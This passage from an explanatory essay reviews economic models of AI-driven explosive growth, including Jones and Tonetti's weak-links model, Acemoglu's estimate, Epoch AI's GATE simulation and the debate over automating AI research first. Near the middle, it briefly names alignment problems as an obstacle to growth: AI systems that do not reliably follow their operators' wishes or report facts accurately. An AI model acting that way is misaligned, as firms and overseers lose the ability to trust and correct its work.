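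Jones and Tonetti's numbers are even less favourable. They set σ at 0.3, while Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 and suggest that anything below a third is perhaps implausible. These figures partly measure different things. Published estimates usually describe how easily firms replace labour with capital. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that puts the average at 0.3 and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that even these are too high for substitution between tasks, because firms can also replace workers by giving machines tasks that people used to do. This is a good reason to doubt the top of Erdil and Besiroglu's range. An elasticity of 0.87 also implies that automating 90% of tasks would raise output nearly 50-million-fold, which is hard to believe.

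With σ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti calculate that making all software infinitely productive would raise American output by less than 1%. Software accounts for about 2% of that output. If AI became infinitely productive at half of all paid work, roughly the part done by thinking rather than by hand, total output in their model would rise by only 18%, even though this work accounts for a third of output.

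However, nobody changes jobs in this calculation. Displaced workers would look for other work, and it would be strange if half the country's labour had no further use. If people and equipment could move freely to the remaining two-thirds of the economy, the gain would be about 78% instead of 18%. In practice, moving would be harder than that. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay with people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. An accountant could learn either job, but probably not quickly.

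Economists often illustrate weak links with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because of a faulty rubber seal called an O-ring. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the formal version to the economist Michael Kremer, who introduced an "O-ring" model of production in 1993. The story makes it sound as if one poor component cancels out everything else. But an O-ring production function multiplies its inputs:

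$$Y = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

In an O-ring economy, output is zero if any input is zero. Otherwise, doubling any one input doubles output, however bad the others are, and doubling nine inputs multiplies output by 512. In the terms used above, σ is 1, so making even one task infinitely productive would make output infinite. An O-ring economy is therefore much less restrictive than the one Jones and Tonetti describe, and someone who expects explosive growth can accept it.

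This reply works only if the inputs can keep increasing. If each *q* is instead the chance of doing a task correctly, it can't exceed 1. Suppose a product works only if all ten steps in making it are done correctly, and people get each step right 90% of the time. About 35% of the products work. If AI does nine of the steps perfectly, 90% of the products work. That is 2.6 times as many, but improving the AI at those nine steps can't raise the number further. Multiplication therefore supports the case for explosive growth far less when AI only prevents mistakes than when it increases how much gets done.

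### How long weak links could last

To estimate how quickly the weak links might disappear, Jones and Tonetti first looked at past automation. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, but the machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, total factor productivity would have grown at least 87% less since then. Automation raises productivity mainly because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the difference is at least 3.6 percentage points a year for American business as a whole.

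That estimate depends heavily on an uncertain measure of past automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and the paper preliminary.

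One set of forecasts uses a model in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. In one version, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether people will always have to do some tasks, because the economy still has so many other tasks left to automate.

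In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. As before, the infinite value only marks the point where the equations stop being realistic.

The computer version is fairly close to what the gradualists expect. Erdil expects remote work to be fully automated around 2045, which falls in the middle of this acceleration. So a model built to show how weak links restrain growth also allows growth to start slowly and then explode within a few decades, but only if kitchens, hospitals and building sites start to improve as computers have. Jones and Tonetti regard their two versions as extremes and expect something in between.

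In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of weak links have been removed, which delays the large gains. He adds that weak links may also bring the dangers forward, because a chain breaks when one link does. Someone who misuses a system that is superhuman at a single skill, such as hacking, could do great damage long before AI can do everything else.

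Critics of the model mostly think that it makes automation too slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that a new idea in the model improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. But if one task held back the whole economy, automating it would be extremely valuable, so real companies would concentrate their research on it. This objection is strong, but spending more on research doesn't guarantee success, as the long effort to build self-driving cars shows. Coey also wants to add digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment and who could do the work now left to people. This would remove the bottleneck, but it assumes that AI can do the tasks in dispute.

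Other replies concern timing. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because its writer expects automation to happen earlier than Jones will consider. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. These replies don't establish how fast AI will learn the hardest tasks, but they do suggest that the disagreement is less about economic theory than it first seems, since Jones and Tonetti's equations also produce explosive growth once the last tasks are automated.

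### Acemoglu's small number

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives a much lower estimate. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by a total of no more than 0.66% over ten years. He expects a somewhat larger effect on output, which MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports as 1.1 to 1.6% over the same period.

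Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a critical essay, explains that he starts from a study which found that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, then uses another study to count only 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. His result of 0.66% therefore implies an average saving of about 14%.

Acemoglu's estimate could hardly have been large, because it covers only 4.6% of tasks. Even if AI did all of them at no cost and every displaced worker moved to another task, output would rise by about 5% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0, and by about 10% if it were 0.5. Acemoglu thinks his estimate may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. Harder tasks depend more on context, and he expects AI to cut costs less on them.

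Economists using much the same method can get very different results. Jones and Tonetti report that in 2024 Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices of data and put the gain at about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate. *contra acemoglu on ai* objects that he claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways it could raise growth.

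Acemoglu's estimate gives reasonable grounds to doubt that chatbots will transform productivity by the early 2030s. It is weak evidence against the gradualist-transformative view, which also expects a slow start. Erdil and Besiroglu consider what would happen if AI could do most or all of the work in the economy, and Acemoglu's calculation doesn't cover that case because it limits AI to one task in twenty.

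### Regulation, land and other obstacles

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and rate how likely each is to block explosive growth. They use "unlikely" for a probability of 10 to 33% and "very unlikely" for 1 to 10%.

| Objection | Chance of blocking explosive growth | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% | Governments restrict AI across most of the world for decades |
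| Land, energy and capital | 10–33% | Scarce inputs stop growth before it reaches 30% |
| Slow automation | 10–33% | Many decades separate the first tasks from the last |
| Alignment problems | 10–33% | Nobody can trust AI with a large share of the work |
| Poor statistics | 10–33% | Agencies miss most of the growth |
| Harder research | 1–10% | New ideas become much harder to find than they are now |
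| Preference for human work | 1–10% | People insist on human labour for much of what they buy |
| Past technologies | 1–10% | AI has no more effect on growth than electricity had |
| Physical limits | 1–10% | The laws of physics stop growth early |

The individual ratings look mild, but if the objections were independent and each had the middle probability in its range, the chance that none of them blocked explosive growth would be only about 24%. Erdil and Besiroglu's higher estimate of 33 to 66% depends heavily on their assumption that the objections succeed or fail together. They offer an argument for this assumption but no data.

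Erdil and Besiroglu discuss regulation at greatest length. Governments could limit the largest training runs, which need so much hardware that they are hard to hide. They could also require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to keep data from AI companies. Erdil and Besiroglu think a visible disaster might persuade governments to act, but they doubt that strict controls would last, because countries would fear falling behind militarily and the money at stake would be enormous. Enforcement would also require more surveillance as training became cheaper. They expect something like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

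Their historical example is England, which from the 1780s tried to stop its industrial technology from leaving the country by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up. The example shows how hard it is to keep a useful technology from crossing borders, but it is less relevant to a law about who may practise medicine, because English manufacturers were always free to use the machines at home.

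Because explosive growth is defined globally, regulation is harder to sustain as an obstacle. Suppose countries with a quarter of the world's output let AI spread freely and grow by 30% a year, while strict rules hold everyone else to 3%. After ten years, the permissive countries produce about 77% of the world's output, and world growth is about 24% a year. To keep growth low, nearly every large economy would have to restrict AI at the same time. But regulation could limit growth without banning AI. A rule that reserves certain tasks for people creates a weak link by law, and if many countries had similar rules, the limits in the worked example would apply even to a technically perfect AI.

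Limits on land and energy are unlikely to prevent explosive growth from starting, though they could end it fairly soon. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use, and towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow a hundredfold without any improvement in efficiency, although their land figures imply about 67-fold. An economy growing at 30% a year would reach that lower limit in 16 years.

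The speed of construction is a more immediate worry, since power stations and factories take time to build. China has sustained growth of around 10% a year, with single years near 15%. Erdil and Besiroglu think growth could plausibly reach double that peak once AI can help with construction. They also make a crude estimate from history. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since the beginning of agriculture, and one new bottleneck, population, has appeared in that time. From this they calculate a 40% chance that another appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They lower that figure because capital and labour together still seem productive enough for growth to accelerate. The estimate is weak evidence either way because it is based on a single earlier bottleneck.

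A preference for human work is easier to quantify. Top chess players still earn money although computers play better, and people may want human teachers and therapists for similar reasons. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that 5 to 10% of today's tasks are like this. With σ at 0.7, output could still grow a thousandfold or more. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, it would grow between 27-fold and 72-fold. Even a 27-fold increase would be explosive if it took a decade, so this preference would prevent explosive growth only if adoption were also slow.

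Alignment problems could have a larger effect, because they might keep people in many more jobs. A firm that can't rely on its AI systems to follow its wishes or get facts right will pay people to check them. Erdil and Besiroglu say that growth could plausibly stay below the threshold if a quarter of tasks remained with people for this reason and σ were about a third. When they discuss human preferences, they call the same values pessimistic but still sufficient for explosive growth. The two cases differ in pace. An eightfold increase might come quickly if people simply preferred human teachers, but unreliable AI would also make firms slow to adopt it.

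Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that statistical agencies would overlook explosive growth. They cite a study which found that counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. Coey (2025), discussing Baumol's cost disease, argues that AI could transform large parts of the economy and greatly raise living standards even if total growth stayed low.

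Physical limits are the weakest of the objections rated very unlikely, because the economy is still so far from them. Research getting harder would not keep growth low by itself, since the number of AI workers can grow explosively without new ideas. The poor record of past technologies is weak evidence against explosive growth if AI can replace workers, but it is relevant to how long replacing them will take.

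Slow automation is the most serious objection for gradualists, because they expect AI to take decades to spread. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it more convincing than most objections, and mention robots as the likeliest cause of delay. If output rose ten-thousandfold over 80 years, growth would average about 12% a year. They think the longest plausible transition is 30 to 40 years. Over that period, growth would average about 26 to 36% a year for a ten-thousandfold increase, but only 12 to 17% for a hundredfold increase.

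Their other reply is that growth would speed up towards the end, as AI removed the last bottlenecks. This works if AI automates the last tasks as quickly as earlier ones. But those tasks will probably be last because they are hard to automate, people want a human to do them, or the law requires one. Gradualists who predict explosive growth therefore need a reason to expect that automation won't slow down at that stage, and the growth models do not provide one.

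## GATE, a simulation of gradual automation

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, derives the pace of automation from how much computing power the world chooses to buy. The growth models described so far mostly take that pace as given. Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025 with a web page where anyone can change the assumptions and rerun the simulation. According to the *GATE* paper, Erdil started the project and built the prototype, Besiroglu coordinated it, and Barnett worked on the text and the settings.

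GATE simulates a feedback loop in which the world spends part of its output on chips and on research into better chips and software. This increases its "effective compute", meaning the number of operations its chips can do in a year, multiplied by how much more each operation achieves than in 2025 because of better software. Some effective compute goes into training AI systems, which determines what tasks they can do. The rest goes into running them, which determines how much of each task they do. Their work raises output, and part of the increase pays for more chips and research.

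### Which tasks AI can do

The share of tasks that AI can do, *f*, depends on *C*, the effective compute used in the largest training run:

$$f = f_0 + (1-f_0)\left(1-\frac{\log_{10}(C^*/C)}{\Delta}\right)$$

Here *f*<sub>0</sub> is the share of tasks that machines already do at the start, about 10%. *C*\* is the compute at which AI can do every task, and Δ is the number of tenfold increases in compute between the first newly automated task and the last. Below that range *f* stays at *f*<sub>0</sub>, and above it *f* is 1.

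By default, Epoch AI sets *C*\* at 10<sup>36.5</sup> operations, based on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimates, which start from the human brain and evolution. The largest training run at the beginning of 2025 used about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The default Δ is about 6, so once automation begins, each tenfold increase in compute lets AI do another 15% of all tasks.

An AI system can also do harder tasks if it runs for longer, just as a chess program plays better when it searches more moves. In GATE, running a system 100 times as long makes up for a training run one-tenth the size. GATE limits the increase in running time to 100,000 times, which has the same effect as about 316 times as much training.

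A digital worker in GATE needs from 10<sup>15</sup> operations a year for the easiest task to 10<sup>24</sup> for the hardest. At GATE's initial hardware prices, the chips would cost a tenth of a cent for the easiest task and $1 million for the hardest, compared with $15,000 in Erdil and Besiroglu's earlier example. When AI can only just do a task, these costs may be up to 100,000 times higher. AI can therefore become able to do a job long before it is cheap enough to replace people, which is one reason automation in GATE is gradual.

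### From automated tasks to output

GATE combines labour with other inputs as follows:

$$Y = A\,T^{1-\alpha-\mu}K^{\alpha}F^{\mu}, \qquad T=\left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

*Y* is output, *A* is total factor productivity, *K* is ordinary capital, and *F* is the fixed supply of land and other natural resources. *T* is the total labour input, which combines the labour *T<sub>i</sub>* on each task *i*. *T<sub>i</sub>* includes both human and digital workers if AI can do the task, and only human workers if it can't.

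The exponents α and μ set how much capital and natural resources contribute to output. Their defaults are 0.35 and zero, so scarce land doesn't limit growth unless a user changes the setting. The default for ρ is −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6. This is twice the value Jones and Tonetti use, but users can choose their value instead.

Users can also choose between two extreme assumptions about displaced workers. By default, they all move immediately to tasks that AI can't do. In the alternative, each worker can do only one task and has no other work once AI takes it over. If digital workers are plentiful and ordinary capital stays the same, the default settings imply that automating a share *f* of tasks multiplies output by

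$$\frac{1}{(1-f)^{1.65}} \;\text{ if everyone moves,} \qquad \frac{1}{1-f} \;\text{ if nobody does.}$$

At 90% automation, output is about 45 times as high if everyone moves and 10 times as high if nobody does. The *GATE* paper says that the choice between these assumptions typically has modest effects on the overall path of growth. An economy growing by 30% a year would make up even this 4.5-fold difference in less than six years. Whether people move hardly matters once AI can do every task.

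### The cost of building quickly

Building chips faster makes each one more expensive, because factories and specialised equipment take time to expand. Let *x* be the chips added in a year as a fraction of those already in use. The GATE equation for this cost implies that buyers pay *p* times the normal price:

$$p=\frac{(1+ax)^{\chi}-1}{\chi a x}$$

The default for *a* is two years, roughly how long it takes to build a chip factory and start production. The exponent χ, which sets how steeply costs rise, is 4. About 30% of chips wear out each year, and just replacing them costs 2.3 times the normal price. Adding as many chips as the world already has costs 10 times the normal price, and adding twice as many costs 39 times.

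Ordinary capital is much easier to expand. Adding an amount equal to the existing stock in one year costs only 1.5 times the normal price. Epoch AI's documentation says that investing as much money as the existing stock is worth would waste around 70% of it, but the equation gives 27%.

### What the simulations show

Epoch's announcement of *GATE* reports three main results:

- **Investment:** Spending on computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Most of it comes before AI produces much, because investors in the simulation anticipate the eventual gains.
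- **Automation:** Even with cautious assumptions, such as modest returns to research, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, or by about 2045.
- **Growth:** While automation is under way, the economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent average of about 3% a year. The gains arrive over roughly a decade, and growth is fastest towards the end.

The growth figures correspond to annual growth of about 6% to 60%, so some simulations fall well short of the 30% threshold for explosive growth. In the default run, the world immediately devotes 20% of its output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, while actual spending on computing was around $200 billion. Epoch calls this result unrealistic and recommends using GATE to understand how the process works rather than to make precise predictions.

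A simpler calculation shows how a slow start can lead to rapid growth. It uses GATE's default equations and assumes that the largest training run grows tenfold every two years, the trend Epoch AI uses to set Δ. It also assumes plentiful digital workers and constant ordinary capital. The growth rates in the table are averages over the preceding five years.

| Start of year | Tasks AI can do | Output if all displaced workers move (2025 = 1) | Yearly growth | Output if none move (2025 = 1) | Yearly growth |
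|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 12% | 1.04 | 1% | 1.02 | 0.5% |
| 2035 | 50% | 2.6 | 20% | 1.8 | 12% |
| 2040 | 88% | 27 | 60% | 7.4 | 33% |

AI can do everything by late 2041. In the full simulation, a scarcity of digital workers on the newest tasks would slow growth, but an increase in ordinary capital would speed it up. Growth in the table accelerates even though AI takes over tasks at a constant rate from 2030, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's account of steady automation.

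GATE therefore offers gradualists an answer to the worry that automation will slow down before it reaches the last tasks. If computing power keeps growing exponentially, AI automates tasks at a steady pace until none are left. But that steady pace follows from the shape of the curve relating computing power to automated tasks, and according to the paper, the model's designers chose that shape for simplicity. If the last tenth of tasks needed far more computing power than the tenth before it, growth could stall at the point where the table shows it taking off.

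### The settings that matter most

Epoch AI finds that the results depend most on how much training compute full automation requires, how early automation begins on the way to that level, and how much progress research spending produces. It considers anything from 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> operations plausible for full automation. If training compute grows at the pace in the table, full automation arrives in 2034 at the low end of that range and in 2050 at the high end.

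Changing Δ makes automation more or less sudden. At the low end of Epoch's range, AI takes over no new tasks until about 2033, then automates all the rest in under nine years. At the high end, automation starts immediately and takes about 17 years. Both paths reach full automation in 2041, so a long period without much economic effect is not evidence against either rapid automation or a later growth explosion.

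### When investors have doubts

GATE can optionally model investors who are unsure how far automation can go. In Epoch AI's example, they initially see a 50% chance that AI will never do more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it will stop at 80%, and a 20% chance that it will eventually do everything. This uncertainty makes them invest less, which slows automation and growth. When AI passes 50% of tasks, they rule out the most pessimistic possibility and become more willing to invest.

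In the example, the investors then put the chance of full automation at 45%, because Epoch splits the discarded probability evenly between the two remaining possibilities. The rule in the *GATE* paper scales up both probabilities in proportion, which gives 40%. This discrepancy is small. A more serious limitation of the setting is that AI always ends up reaching the highest level of automation that investors considered possible, so the outcome never falls short of their expectations. For example, the simulation can't produce a run in which investors spend trillions of dollars expecting full automation and AI stalls at 80%.

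Another optional setting reduces spending on research. A company that discovers a better algorithm can't keep all the benefits because competitors will copy it, so companies tend to spend less on research than would be best for everyone. With this setting on, GATE understates the returns to research when it calculates spending, so chips and software improve more slowly.

The paper and the documentation differ on whether the setting lowers the actual returns to research. In the paper's description, investors underestimate research that is still as productive as ever. According to the documentation, the setting also lowers the actual benefits to society, which would make the runs more pessimistic.

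### An economy with a perfect planner

Without these settings, a single planner makes every investment decision for the whole world, knows in advance how much compute each task requires, and tries to maximise what people can consume over time. Initial spending is enormous because a planner who is certain that AI will eventually do all work has good reason to build chips long before they pay for themselves. Real companies have to raise money from people who disagree about the future, and they may delay releasing a system or rush it out to beat a competitor.

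The planner also makes GATE hard to test, because a planned economy has no wages, prices or interest rates. If investors expected growth of 60% a year, interest rates should already be rising. The *GATE* paper suggests building a version with markets, whose predicted interest rates could be compared with actual ones.

Several of the other simplifications make automation too easy:

- **Data:** Training requires only compute, although useful data may run out, especially for physical work.
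- **Robots:** Software can replace people at any task without a body.
- **Tasks:** The list of tasks never changes, so people can't move into kinds of work that don't exist yet. The order in which AI learns tasks is also fixed, whatever each would be worth.
- **Very large training runs:** The paper cites work by Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph which found that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>31</sup> operations. By default, full automation in GATE needs at least 10<sup>30</sup> operations, even with the best possible software and the longest running times.

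The fixed order could also make automation too slow, which was Coey's objection to Jones and Tonetti's model. Leaving out technological progress outside AI makes growth too slow as well. According to the paper, including it would often make growth hyperbolic and future consumption unlimited, which the planner's calculation could not easily handle. GATE therefore can't produce the accelerating growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's main model. Its explosive growth comes from accumulating machines and digital workers and eventually levels off.

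Epoch AI warns that GATE's predictions are likely to be poor close to full automation and afterwards. For example, once AI can do everything people do, the planner stops training new systems, as if nothing beyond human abilities could be useful. This seriously weakens GATE as support for a forecast of explosive growth, because the model is least reliable in the period when growth is fastest.

GATE's calculations are also hard to check. The program searches for the best plan by making repeated small improvements, a method that can get stuck on a plan that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The paper's appendix still contains an unfinished note suggesting that someone explain how the program avoids this.

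Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes GATE as having more than forty parameters and a "clunky" solution method, and says the optional settings can make it especially unstable. As of February 2026, Epoch had shared the code with only a few collaborators. When the article's author asked Anthropic's Claude Code to rebuild the website from the paper and documentation, the copy gave very different results. Growth started at 5 to 6% a year, fell to 3% as automation increased, and returned to 5 to 6% around full automation. The author attributed the difference to the copy and joked that most economists would find its slower growth more plausible. The failure suggests that the published description is not enough to reproduce the model easily, though it doesn't show that the original is wrong.

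### Research in the simulation

Growth in GATE comes from AI doing ordinary work, but this doesn't support the gradualist claim that broad automation matters more than research, because the simulation relies heavily on research to make that automation possible. At the start of the simulation, software becomes about 70% more efficient each year and hardware 27.5%. Without further improvements in either, reaching full automation within 20 years would require about $500 trillion worth of chips at 2025 prices, more than the world's entire capital stock, which GATE puts at $450 trillion.

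The simulation also leaves out the feedback that matters most to people who expect an intelligence explosion, in which more capable AI systems directly speed up AI research. Progress in chips and software depends on how much the planner spends on research and how hard new ideas are to find. A richer economy can afford more research, but more capable AI does not make each dollar of research spending more productive. GATE therefore can't show what would happen if AI systems became excellent AI researchers before they could do most other jobs.

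By default, GATE also assumes that better algorithms can never make computing more than 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025. If the world stopped adding chips, used all of them for training, and reached that limit immediately, full automation would still take about a century, although AI could learn to do around 85% of tasks in the first ten years. Users who think software could improve much further can raise the limit, and Epoch AI considers values up to a trillion plausible.

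Epoch's publications also give different values for the productivity of software research. The documentation says that if research spending grows by 1%, software efficiency eventually grows by 1.25%. The values in the *GATE* paper imply only 0.44%, because the paper adjusts one of the two relevant parameters for the rising cost of research but not the other. The documentation gives 1 as the threshold for accelerating progress, and the two values fall on opposite sides of it.

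## Why research automation is not expected to lead

The heads of the leading AI companies mostly expect AI to change the world through science. Dario Amodei of Anthropic lists five ways AI could benefit humanity, three of which are research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks about curing all diseases, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks AI's effect on scientific progress will probably "surpass everything else". Erdil and Barnett disagree in their 2025 Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.

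Gradualists who expect explosive growth argue that research contributes less to growth than people assume, and that AI will be able to do most ordinary jobs before it can do everything a researcher does. They also doubt that AI could keep speeding up its own development without many more chips. One of these arguments could be wrong even if the others are right. For example, even if research adds little to economic output, AI could still take over AI research early and improve very quickly.

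### How much growth comes from research

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that research funded by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American total factor productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for public research, based on an estimate by the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens. Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year over the same period, so research accounted for roughly a fifth of the increase. About half came from giving workers more machines and other capital. Better management, the spread of existing knowledge and learning by doing explained much of the rest.

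A 1% increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6%, which Erdil and Barnett think is probably five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. American employers spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Competitors and customers also get most of the benefit of a company's research, so companies have less reason to use AI for research. Erdil and Barnett accept that using AI only for research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they expect using it for ordinary work to add more.

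However, their estimate of research's contribution excludes the machines that firms buy because of it. If technology stopped improving, each extra machine would add less output than the last, and firms would eventually stop adding them. In the standard growth model, where a 1% increase in capital raises output by about 0.3%, a lasting 0.4-point increase in productivity growth leads to enough investment to raise labour productivity growth by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57 points. By that measure, research accounts for 30% of the growth instead of 20%. Research is also hard to separate from capital because, as Jones and Tonetti found, past productivity growth came mainly from better machines, which people had to design.

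A bigger problem is that research seems to be the best use of the first AI workers, judging by the figures in the Epoch AI essay. Suppose a country gains AI workers equal to 1% of its labour force. In ordinary jobs, they would raise output by 0.6%. If they all went into research instead, they would increase research labour by about 20%. If a percentage increase in research raises output a fifth as much as the same increase in labour, output would eventually rise by about 2.2%, or about 1.1% if labour is only half of what research needs.

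Adding more AI workers to research would soon bring diminishing returns. If a 1% increase in each input keeps raising output by the same percentage as it does now, the most productive split is at most one worker in research for every five in ordinary jobs, compared with one for every 20 today. Erdil and Barnett are therefore right that most AI workers would do ordinary work, but research could employ a much larger share of them than of human workers.

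Critics also object to measuring value by economic output. A cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than it would add to GDP. Governments might automate weapons and chip research first because it would give them more power, even if automating offices would do more for growth. These objections are good reasons not to assume that governments and companies will act on Erdil and Barnett's claim about output, though they don't refute the claim itself.

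### A conflict with the 2023 growth model

Giving research a smaller role complicates Erdil's own forecast. In their 2023 growth model, he and Besiroglu used an estimate of 0.32 for the effect of research, based on the assumption that research accounts for all growth in total factor productivity. In the 2025 essay, Erdil and Barnett call this assumption "unsupported".

If the effect of research is a fifth of labour's 0.6, it is only 0.12. The total, which must exceed 1 for growth to accelerate, then falls from 1.22 to 1.02, so growth still accelerates, but far more slowly. Assuming that researchers don't duplicate one another's work, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 47-fold if the total is 1.22. If the total is 1.02, output has to rise by a factor of about two million billion, so for practical purposes growth no longer accelerates.

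Erdil and Barnett suggest that a larger economy would also become more productive through learning by doing. Firms get better at making things as they make more of them, so extra output can raise productivity without formal research. Suppose that everything apart from research adds 0.4 points a year to productivity growth while output grows by 2.5%. If all 0.4 points came from experience, a 1% increase in output would eventually raise productivity by 0.16%, and the total would return to 1.18.

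That would make up most of the difference, but the assumption is generous. Part of the 0.4 points comes from weaker firms copying stronger ones, which stops once the weaker firms catch up. Another part comes from better management, which doesn't follow automatically from producing more. Nobody knows how much learning would remain in an economy where AI workers had replaced most of the people who now learn on the job.

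The forecast has other support. If doubling capital and labour doubled output, the two would contribute 1 instead of 0.9, and even a small effect of research would push the total clearly above 1. In the 2023 paper's simpler model, cheap AI workers alone can produce growth of 30% a year, without any research. But a gradualist who accepts the essay's accounting should rely more on cheap AI workers and less on new ideas continually accelerating growth.

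### Which jobs AI would take over first

AI does well at tasks that involve only reasoning. To see how much of science is work of this kind, Erdil and Barnett looked up medical scientists in O\*NET, an American database of what people do in different occupations. They judged that an AI with only reasoning skills could do 6 of the 14 listed tasks, including writing grant applications and articles. The other 8 included preparing tissue samples, using electron microscopes and handling toxic materials safely. Only one of the five most important tasks required reasoning alone.

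Erdil and Barnett had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they required only reasoning, complex use of a computer, or physical presence. Much of the work fell into the last two groups. An AI that could do all of it would have to manage long projects, work with other people and run experiments. Erdil and Barnett think such an AI could already do most ordinary jobs, so they expect large-scale automation outside research to come first.

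This is a good argument about medicine, but a runaway loop in AI development requires automating only the work of AI researchers, who do nearly all of it on computers. O\*NET is also a poor guide to their jobs. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho note that O\*NET's closest occupation has tasks as vague as analysing problems "involving computer hardware and software". They listed more than sixty tasks of their own, such as watching a training run for faults, and scored each from 0 to 5 for how far AI had automated it. They warn that AI may eventually make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, so it might never need to do some of these tasks.

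In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argues that real workplaces are messy and full of details that coding tests leave out, so he doesn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate than other remote work.

However, companies don't necessarily automate the easiest job first. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that every serious competitor in the AI race is trying to automate AI research, because success there would help with everything else. It predicts that AI will take over this work fairly steadily, while teachers and novelists will see little change for longer, then a more abrupt change.

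There are also practical reasons to automate AI research first. AI researchers are very well paid, so replacing them can be worthwhile even when the AI is expensive to run. A failed experiment does much less harm than a failed surgery, and few regulations require a human to do the work. AI companies also know the job well and can record their own staff doing it. But they still don't know how to train an AI to recognise which ideas are worth pursuing, because it may take months to find out whether an idea was good.

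Erdil and Barnett advised AI companies that selling tools for ordinary office work would be more profitable than building brilliant scientific reasoners. The early success of coding tools doesn't settle whether they were right, because programming is both ordinary office work that companies will pay to automate and a large part of AI research.

The scenario *AI 2027* predicts the opposite order. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, described the sequence on the AI risk podcast AXRP (*50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*). AI first automates coding, then research, and goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Robots that build more robots transform the physical economy only after that. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, quote a similar claim that automating AI research is "enough" because the automated researchers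 would then solve whatever was stopping AI from doing everything else.

The order in which work is automated determines how much warning people get. If Erdil and Barnett are right, workers in many industries will lose their jobs in several waves before growth or medicine changes dramatically, and voters will have time to react. If AI research is automated first, the most important changes could happen inside a few companies while most workplaces still look much the same.

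### How AI could speed up its own development

Automated researchers would run on chips. If they made AI software twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many of them, and the larger group could look for the next improvement. But improvements get harder to find, so progress accelerates only if the number of automated researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

Economists describe this with the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research, needs nothing except more researchers and wastes no effort on duplicated work, each doubling of efficiency takes

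$$2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. When *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long. If the first takes a year, all the later ones would in theory fit into the next four years. When *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last and the loop fades.

Tadepalli (2026) compares published estimates of *r* in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The central values include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Since the estimates fall on both sides of 1, Erdil and Barnett can reasonably say that a runaway loop would be about as likely as not if it required only researchers.

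Gradualists think automating researchers isn't enough, because researchers learn which ideas work by running experiments, and those use a lot of compute. Erdil and Barnett note that both AI software efficiency and the compute used for experiments have grown three- to fourfold a year, faster than in other kinds of software. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, though they admit it doesn't show how well extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

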